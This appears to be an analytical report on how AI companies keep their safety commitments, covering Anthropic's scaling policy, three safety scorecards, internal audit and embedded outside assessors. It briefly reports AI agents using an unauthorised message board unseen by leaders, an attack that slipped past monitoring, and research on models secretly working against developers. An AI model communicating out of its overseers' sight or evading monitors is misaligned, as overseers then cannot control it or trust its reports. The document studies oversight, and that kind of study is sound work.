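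The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they could agree that Anthropic was inconsistent without agreeing on what it should do. Their strongest point, which concerns the second step of the argument, is that a company near the front of the field is itself one of the competitors that make it harder for others to pause.

Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. He now proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI, and control the pace of the most advanced development. A law that bound all the leading developers would remove much of the problem with pausing alone. Until one exists, Anthropic's decision rests on its own estimate that its presence does more to make the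 race safer than to speed it up.

### Who signs off

Under version 3.4, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant training and release decisions, interprets unclear passages, reviews major contracts and receives complaints. The officer must also make sure the work gets sufficient resources, a step that most safety frameworks omit, but the policy does not give the officer a budget.

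Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its public models every three to six months. The report also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that do large-scale research on their own. It sets out the dangers Anthropic considered, the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify that risk.

Internal experts write the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and make the final decision on any development or release plans that follow from it. They send the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

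The board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, for instance on the claim that other companies' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and governments.

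This rule makes it harder to use competition as an excuse, but it also tempts the chief executive and the officer to conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, since that avoids the extra approval. The policy doesn't name anyone else to decide whether marginal risk played a major role, although the board and the trust could object after reading the report.

Employees provide another check. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It must now share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of those staff receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to circulate widely. Two hundred readers is still a lot, and some will know whether the report describes their own work accurately. The policy does not specify how Anthropic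 chooses these readers.

Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. An updated procedure that Anthropic (2026) published in March also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

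The quarterly update prevents executives from hiding a complaint about a breach, but it may not help staff who only ask for more protection, as two OpenAI employees did before the Hugging Face attack.

### Lapses, and a review of procedure

Anthropic has admitted to breaking the policy in small ways. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year and listed four shortcomings:

- it finished one round of tests three days late
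- it replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy
- some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers
- tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That seems right for the three-day delay, but the third is more serious because a test that underestimates a model can lead the company to apply safeguards that are too weak.

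Anthropic relaxed the rule for two of the four. It extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, because rushed tests are worse. It also dropped the fixed safety margin, which was meant to ensure that a model trained with six times as much effective computing power would still be below the threshold, because nobody could reliably predict what such a model would do. But a later report of full compliance is less impressive if the company can relax a rule after failing to meet it.

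Some changes were easy to miss. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to define the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found that the company had dropped this promise. The version history on Anthropic's website did not clearly mention the change, but a marked-up copy linked from the page did. The changelog in version 3.4 now states it openly. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its new security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of customers was the greater danger.

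Anthropic is supposed to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a Risk Report and that the board had received it, without assessing whether the report's conclusions were correct. The review could still catch late tests, missing approvals and complaints that never reached the board.

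Anthropic does not promise to publish the review, however, and its public log of policy updates up to May 2026 does not mention one. Anthropic itself reported the 2024 lapses. Unless the review is published, outsiders have to trust the company about whether it followed its rules as well as about how dangerous its models are.

Risk Reports should help, because each must describe noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards differed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described. They must also look back at decisions to use risky models internally between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, describes the limitations of the company's internal monitoring and includes a review by Claude, its own model, of the company's misalignment assessment. The review may catch errors of reasoning, but Claude is not an independent reviewer of the safety of Claude models.

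### Goals met, postponed and retired

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company is failing to meet it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals the company has completed or changed, so readers can compare that wording with the results.

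| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two |
| Study how keeping customers' data for longer could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, but set no follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as done on 8 July |
| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's constitution, the public document on how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Did most of it, then retired the goal on 19 October |
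| Become better at finding jailbreaks than outside participants in its bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak result is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared it with people competing for rewards. The test covered eight questions on each of three generations of filters. Of the 24 combinations, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the competitions took weeks or months. Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the result itself, but it had published the test months in advance.

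One security project fell behind at first. Its aim was to explore how Anthropic would work under extreme security, including on computers cut off from outside networks. In May the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to free people and resources for more immediate security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built and tested prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done little work on physical security, which was also part of the goal.

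Anthropic fell short of its constitution goal in a different way. It had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are well behaved, which means attacking those arguments to find weaknesses. It conceded on the Roadmap that it had not done this as extensively as it intended (Anthropic, 2026). It also set up a process to check samples of training material against the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the process routinely. The process may have found nothing new because the training material was fine or because the check was poor. Stopping it may be a sensible way to save effort, but training methods may change later.

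Anthropic labelled this goal "retired" and has not labelled any of the five "missed". It explained each change in enough detail for a reader to disagree with the label, which is more than most companies offer. Outsiders lost more from the change on data retention. Anthropic said it was working on a major project but that a public deadline would not help, because other internal pressures were enough. The Roadmap is supposed to create this kind of pressure, and without a date nobody outside the company can tell whether the project is late.

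### The research threshold in November

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its policy's threshold for automated AI research. It acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective, and it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

Under the new policy, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

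On 10 November Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card assessed a single model and the prospectus assessed the direction of the company's research.

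Anthropic was cautious in declaring the threshold met before any released model had clearly crossed it. The declaration also came earlier than the company had planned for. In its Roadmap as of October, Anthropic thought AI might reach this level as soon as early 2027 and expected to have most of the safeguards for it ready by then. Two of these safeguards, automated investigations of attacks and central logging of all critical development work, had target dates of 1 January 2027. A broad programme of security improvements was not due until July.

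Under the old promise, Anthropic might have had to stop training until its safeguards were ready. Version 3.4, which was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, requires a halt only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies. The release pause of 30 November was therefore probably voluntary, and Anthropic can probably end it when it likes.

Even the outside review may remain optional. Anthropic must commission one when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the research threshold. On a literal reading, a finding about the company's overall progress does not trigger this requirement, because no single model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic will have to discuss in its next regular Risk Report, due by February 2027, whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the safeguards it recommends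 to everyone else.

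## Scoring companies against their published commitments

Scorecards compare more companies, but in less depth than a study that follows one company's promises through every version of its policy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on promises they had made to the American government. The nonprofit SaferAI scored the commitments in companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives companies letter grades for their overall safety practices.

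| | Wang and colleagues | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Rubric | 30 yes/no questions | 65 criteria, each scored 0–100% | 37 indicators in six graded areas |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications, to the end of 2024 | Safety frameworks only | Publications, news, test results and a survey, to 3 June 2026 |
| Scorers | The researchers | Four researchers | Seven outside experts |
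| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Middle | 52% (average) | 18% (median) | D- (median) |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated pictures and sound.

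Wang and colleagues turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes/no questions. A company earned a point if its own publications showed it had done what the wording asked. The researchers read each company's main documents and used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for more. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so that each company controlled the evidence about itself.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. All six had signed in the first round, so they had 17 months to produce evidence before the study's cut-off. Apple had five months, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

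Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17%. Three questions covered this commitment: whether a company secures the weights against outsiders, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Together, the 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

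A company that scores zero may still protect its weights. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Others may say little about security to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but secrecy is only a partial excuse. Amazon's safety framework devotes nearly three pages to security and names the encryption standards the company uses. SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for this, the highest score of the twelve companies it examined. Amazon evidently did not think this much detail would help an attacker.

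Yes/no questions also hide differences of degree. Two companies can both pass the question on advancing safety research even if one does far more of it.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

SaferAI examined frameworks from the same twelve companies as METR. It measured how much the companies promise in these documents, rather than counting the elements each document contains, and used practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance as its standard. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may".

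One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, and two colleagues then checked everything for consistency. SaferAI published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute a particular judgement, such as whether a vague paragraph deserves 25% or 50%.

SaferAI also combined the highest score any company earned on each criterion to see what companies could achieve by copying one another.

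| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

SaferAI has revised some figures since it first published the study in December 2025, but some passages in the latest version still give 28% for risk analysis and 51% overall, while the table gives 39% for risk analysis. The 39% is more plausible because a combination of the companies' best answers should score higher than the best single company, and OpenAI alone scored 28%. The four areas count equally, so using 39% gives an overall score of 54%.

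Risk governance, which covers who decides, who advises and who checks, has the largest gap. Good practices are scattered across companies. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk. OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. A company could score close to 75% on governance by copying arrangements that others have written down. Copying would help less with risk analysis, because no company has a good method for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

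Companies can copy a promise more easily than they can keep it, though. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five leading developers. SaferAI suggests that leading developers could learn from these companies, but also that companies with weaker models can more easily make ambitious promises because they feel less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which then came third overall. SaferAI disclosed its role, but scorers may more readily see the merits of a document they helped write.

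Scoring successive versions of a framework by the same rubric is a good way to catch small changes in wording that someone reading only the new version would miss. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its framework, but in version 3.0 it mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give them more information. SaferAI lowered both companies' scores.

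### Letter grades from seven experts

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on each company and gave it to a panel of academics and policy specialists. The experts graded whole areas, such as risk assessment or governance, and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades but kept individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split among the experts.

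Anthropic received a C+, with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute apparently rounds down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, though one passage of the report calls its grade a C+. If all seven experts had graded all six areas, raising three or four of those 42 grades by one step would have lifted OpenAI to a C+. Not every expert graded every area, so fewer might have been enough. OpenAI's fall from the C+ it received in the previous edition therefore means less than the difference between its C and Anthropic's C+.

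This index also uses news reports, so it can count harm that a company's policies don't mention. The panel gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, partly because Grok generated sexualised images of real people. SaferAI's method could not have counted those images because xAI's framework did not cover them.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several prominent panellists share its concerns. Two of the indicators favour companies that cooperate with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A company could run careful tests and still oppose that prohibition. But these are only two of 37 indicators and cannot explain the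 large gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about controls within a product, although customers can also leave them out. It does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework, after promising at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one.

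### Why good documents can beat good practice

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to write down. Suppose one company investigates every serious alert within an hour but publishes nothing about it, while another publishes a detailed plan for investigating alerts but has nobody to carry it out. A scorer who reads only their documents will give the second company the higher score.

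xAI shows how this can happen. SaferAI gave it 75% for promising to publish information about risk, a joint top score. But in July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a *model card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations, despite having promised to share evaluation results. SaferAI notes this failure in its study, but its rubric scores only the promise.

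Silence is also weaker evidence than disclosure when many careful companies stay silent. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all companies protect their weights well. Of those, 30% publish evidence of it, while 5% of the others publish equally convincing evidence. A company that publishes such evidence has an 86% chance of being well protected. A company that publishes nothing still has a 42% chance, not far below the initial 50%. The 11 zeros for weight security are therefore weak evidence of poor protection, and the points earned by the other five companies are more informative.

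Asking companies directly helps only a little. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies how far they had implemented their safety frameworks. OpenAI answered that implementation was in progress, Anthropic and Meta that theirs were substantially implemented, and Google DeepMind that its framework was fully implemented. Google DeepMind's answer does not make it the most reliable of the four, because a framework that demands little is easier to implement fully. SaferAI had scored an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework at 20%, against 33% for OpenAI's. OpenAI may also have answered more frankly than the others.

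A company's accurate answer can still fail to reveal a gap in its monitoring. OpenAI told the institute that it monitored all its standard internal coding agents, but those monitors did not cover the test that led to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. That same month, the institute published an index that ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June.

The survey did find a related weakness at OpenAI, which admitted that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after many of its staff were already using the model. The institute recommended assessing the risks before broad internal use. Companies could have avoided such criticism by declining to answer the survey, and four of the nine declined.

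### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on *superalignment*, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised that over the next four years the team would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, which was unusually specific for a funding promise.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

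These accounts come from one side of an internal dispute, and the promise was vague enough to argue about. OpenAI did not say whether the team would get a fifth of those machines continuously for four years or a fixed amount of computing spread over the period. OpenAI could deliver a fixed amount late in the period without breaking the promise. Because OpenAI based the figure on what it had secured by July 2023, the team's share would shrink as the company added computing power. If the total increased tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

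The White House study could not have settled the dispute, because Wang and colleagues accepted company blog posts as evidence but excluded journalism. OpenAI's announcement could therefore count in its favour on the questions about safety research and staff, while Fortune's report could not count against it. OpenAI came first even though the study's cut-off was seven months after that report. The Future of Life Institute's method would allow experts to consider the report, but they would have to decide how far to trust anonymous sources. OpenAI could resolve most of the dispute by publishing what the team requested and received each month.

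### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the public first got access.

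Labelling the model "experimental" does not change what someone could misuse it to do. If that label allowed a company to delay its report, the company could release a model to millions of people before publishing any safety results. Experts also complained that the model card gave little detail and did not mention Google's own safety framework. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was fulfilling them.

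If a scorecard only records whether a company reports its safety evaluations, Google would fail on 15 April and could pass two days later. A score given at the end of the year would not show the delay. Scorers could fix this without inside information by counting the days between public access and publication, since an average delay of 22 days would be much more informative than a "yes".

Scorers also need to check the contents of model cards. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after the final safety tests, and had not mentioned them in the summary on its model card. Such small changes may well be harmless, but readers of the card could not know that Google had tested a slightly different version. The institute also prints this answer in OpenAI's column, presumably by mistake.

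### Data that would make a real test possible

SaferAI concedes that judging how good a process is would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work. Most of the data would be ordinary business records, which a company needs anyway to know whether its staff follow its rules.

| Step | Useful records | What they would show |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Share of training runs, tests and customer use that monitors cover; results on planted cases | Whether anything important goes unmonitored |
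| Triage and escalate | Times when an alert arrived, someone read it and a manager heard of it; a sample of closed alerts | Whether warnings reach people who can act |
| Decide | Safety staff's recommendations, objections and the final decisions | How often managers overrule them, and why |
| Fund | Computing power and posts requested, approved and delivered | Whether promised resources arrive |
| Implement | Dates when a safeguard started on each product and internal system | Whether some users or staff go unprotected |
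| Verify | Repeat tests and later incidents of the same kind | Whether the safeguard works |

Scorers would also need to know how many alerts a company chose its examples from. Twenty well-handled alerts prove little if the company picked them from 10,000. If a reviewer instead chooses 60 at random and finds that staff handled all of them properly, the failure rate across all alerts is probably below 5%. At half an hour each, one person could check 60 alerts in about a week, which is little work for a company that spends millions on monitoring. The sample would not cover problems that never triggered an alert, so the reviewer should also plant some test cases.

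Companies may object that these records contain personal data and security secrets. A reviewer could read them inside the company and publish only totals, such as the share of serious alerts that reached a manager within an hour. Companies may be tempted to meet a published target without improving, for instance by classifying fewer alerts as serious, so the reviewer would also need to check the classifications.

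With data like this, researchers could also test whether companies' scores on existing scorecards predict how often their staff miss deadlines or how many serious incidents they have per million hours of agent work. With only twelve companies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.58, which is fairly strong, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They would learn more by following the same company for several years and checking whether its staff handle alerts better after it strengthens its framework.

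## Internal auditors and outside assessors inside AI companies

Records of alerts, objections and budget requests would show how well a company handles risk, but outsiders can rarely read them. Internal auditors can, because they are employees who check the company's processes and report to its board. An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Large banks have long had both internal auditors and government examiners working on site. Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in embedded assessors only in autumn 2026.

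### What an internal auditor checks

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines internal audit as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. The team typically reports to the board's audit committee.

An internal auditor's job differs from other safety work. If a company builds a filter to stop a chatbot from writing scam messages, a model evaluator measures how well the model writes them, a red team tries to get past the filter, and the risk team advises on whether the filter is good enough for launch. The internal auditor, who may never need to talk to the chatbot, asks whether the red team tested the version that customers use, whether anyone fixed what it found, and what happened to the risk team's objections.

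Schuett argues that an audit team could find risk practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the remaining risk. It could also take reports from whistleblowers. With such a team, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack could have taken their concern to someone who did not answer to those executives.

Schuett concedes that audits add friction, because staff have to stop and explain their work. Senior management can also capture the auditors. A chief executive who sets their budget and decides their promotions has plenty of influence over what they write, even if they are formally independent. The auditors' ability to recognise bad practice also limits how useful an audit can be.

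That last limit matters more for AI than for most industries because the field has not agreed on good practice. An auditor can easily check whether a company keeps a promise to answer alerts within 30 minutes, but it is much harder to judge whether 30 minutes is soon enough or whether the monitors look for the right things. Internal audit is therefore most useful for catching companies that break their own rules, as many of the companies in these cases did.

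### Scope, staffing and access

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sorts possible audits into three levels:

- **Model:** whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what a model can really do, and whether filters block harmful answers
- **System:** whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in practice
- **Governance:** who may approve a release, who may override them, and whether warnings reach them

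Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date as people invent new jailbreaks. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid the longest, because committees change less often than models do. The paper finds that outside groups already test models, but it finds little sign that anyone checks the governance of a whole company. A developer starting from nothing should probably begin with a governance audit. In OpenAI's July incident, the monitors did not cover the test and early sightings did not reach the right leaders. A model audit could have missed both problems.

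The paper favours a mixed staffing arrangement in which a permanent chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. An entirely in-house team keeps secrets more easily than an outside firm but may be less independent. The chief audit executive proposes an audit plan, which the board approves. The board should also decide the executive's pay and dismissal, or reporting directly to the board will not protect the executive from management.

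Companies could run audits yearly, quarterly, after an incident or continuously. A yearly cycle is slow for developers that release a major model about every 110 days, since three launches could go through a faulty process before anyone examined it. But few companies need to re-examine their committees every month. The paper recommends auditing different subjects at different frequencies, so a company might check its logs continuously and its approval rules once a year.

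The paper also distinguishes four kinds of information that auditors might see. In May, OpenAI's agents were using an unauthorised message board, and the company's leaders did not know. An auditor investigating why they did not know could have used all four kinds.

| Information | Examples | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Policies, organisation charts | Who was responsible for hearing about it |
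| Procedural | Internal reports, designs of controls | How staff were supposed to pass it on |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether they did, and who received it |
| Technical | Logs, code, test results | What the agents had written to one another |

An auditor who sees only policies and charts could conclude that the company has a good escalation process even if nobody uses it. But giving auditors more access also increases security risk. The paper suggests giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long it lasts, and letting them read the most sensitive material only in a controlled environment.

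### One audit from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a company promises that when an analyst marks a conversation as a possible threat to someone's life, a manager who can call the police will read it within an hour. An internal auditor tests whether the company keeps this promise.

The auditor first takes the list of last quarter's 2,400 flagged conversations directly from the monitoring system, because a list from the team under audit might leave some out. She suspects that problems are worse at night and on weekends, so she randomly draws 60 conversations from those periods and 60 from all other times.

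| | Working hours | Nights and weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Marked conversations | 1,800 | 600 |
| Sample | 60 | 60 |
| Late cases in the sample | 2 | 18 |
| Estimated late cases overall | 60 | 180 |

For evidence, she compares the time when the analyst marked each conversation with the time when a manager opened it. The company's own dashboard shows 99% of cases on time, but it measures only until the system sends the message. She also reads 60 conversations that analysts dismissed, because neither measure includes threats that nobody marked.

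She estimates that 240 of the 2,400 conversations, or 10%, waited too long. Dividing the 20 late cases by the 120 in the sample would give 17%, which is too high because night cases make up half of the sample but only a quarter of the full list. The true total could be roughly 130 to 350, but the gap between day and night is far too large to be chance.

Interviews show that the delays occur because at night the messages go to a shared inbox that nobody has to read until morning. Her written finding sets out the promise, the delays, their cause and the possible consequences. The managers can correct factual mistakes in it before it goes to the board's audit committee, but they can't change its conclusion.

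The head of operations agrees that, within 30 days, a manager will be on call every night and the system will phone that manager. If he had refused because of the cost, he would have had to tell the board that he accepted the delays, and the board could have overruled him.

Three months later the auditor draws 60 new night and weekend cases and finds that three were late, all from one holiday weekend when the rota had a gap. She also checks that analysts are still marking about as many conversations as before, because marking fewer is the easiest way to meet a deadline. The finding stays open until the company fixes the holiday rota.

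This audit tests speed but barely tests judgement. OpenAI might well have passed it in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the conversations reached people who considered calling the police. To test judgement, the auditor would need to have a threat specialist reread a sample of cases without knowing what the managers had decided, and then compare the specialist's conclusions with the managers' decisions.

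### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished or nearly finished models, though OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Evaluators cannot test these procedures by sending questions to a model.

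In September 2026, leading developers promised outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and have company computers and a place to work.

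Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's reason for using outside assessors. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can instead read the evidence and publish their conclusions.

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with less access. For a 2025 review, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, it read the full version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the company's redactions were reasonable (METR, 2026).

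The clearest published criticism came in May, when METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. This criticism does not show that the risk was high, but it is useful assurance because a company's board should know when the argument for a conclusion is bad, even if the conclusion is right.

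A later review shows how much the terms have changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an agreement that predated the October announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

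Under the new terms Anthropic has no veto, but it has made much more use of its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said the details were confidential and could help other developers move faster.

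That reason is believable because a rival would learn a lot from details of how Anthropic automates its research. But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the loss worse, because another expert might have read the evidence differently. Greater access may well lead to more redaction, because assessors who see more secrets have more that they cannot publish.

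### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
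- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let it assess the monitors.
- **Goodfire** will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make safety improvements.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

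These are sensible subjects, but each is narrow. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends covering at least the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The OpenAI projects concentrate on alignment, with some work on monitoring. None is mainly about agents' permissions or how managers respond to warnings. Apollo's project lasts four months and Transluce's only six weeks.

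On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this promise. Two of the assessors have also criticised it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

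None of the OpenAI projects has yet produced a public report, so outsiders can judge only the projects' terms. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, and Apollo's project should run into 2027.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Set separately for each; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
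| Scope | Risk assessments, including of AI-assisted research | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay of publication | Anthropic has no veto but sees reports first to make redactions | OpenAI sees reports first and can request a delay |
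| Disputes | METR can say publicly that Anthropic redacted something and whether it mattered | Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Payment | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides equipment, workspace and computing power |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it | OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts and reportedly considered buying Goodfire |

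### What the terms would hide

The most restrictive term in Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. If Transluce had found warning signs in that model beforehand, it could have told the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report, but not the public. The warning could have prevented the attack, but only if the committee had acted on it.

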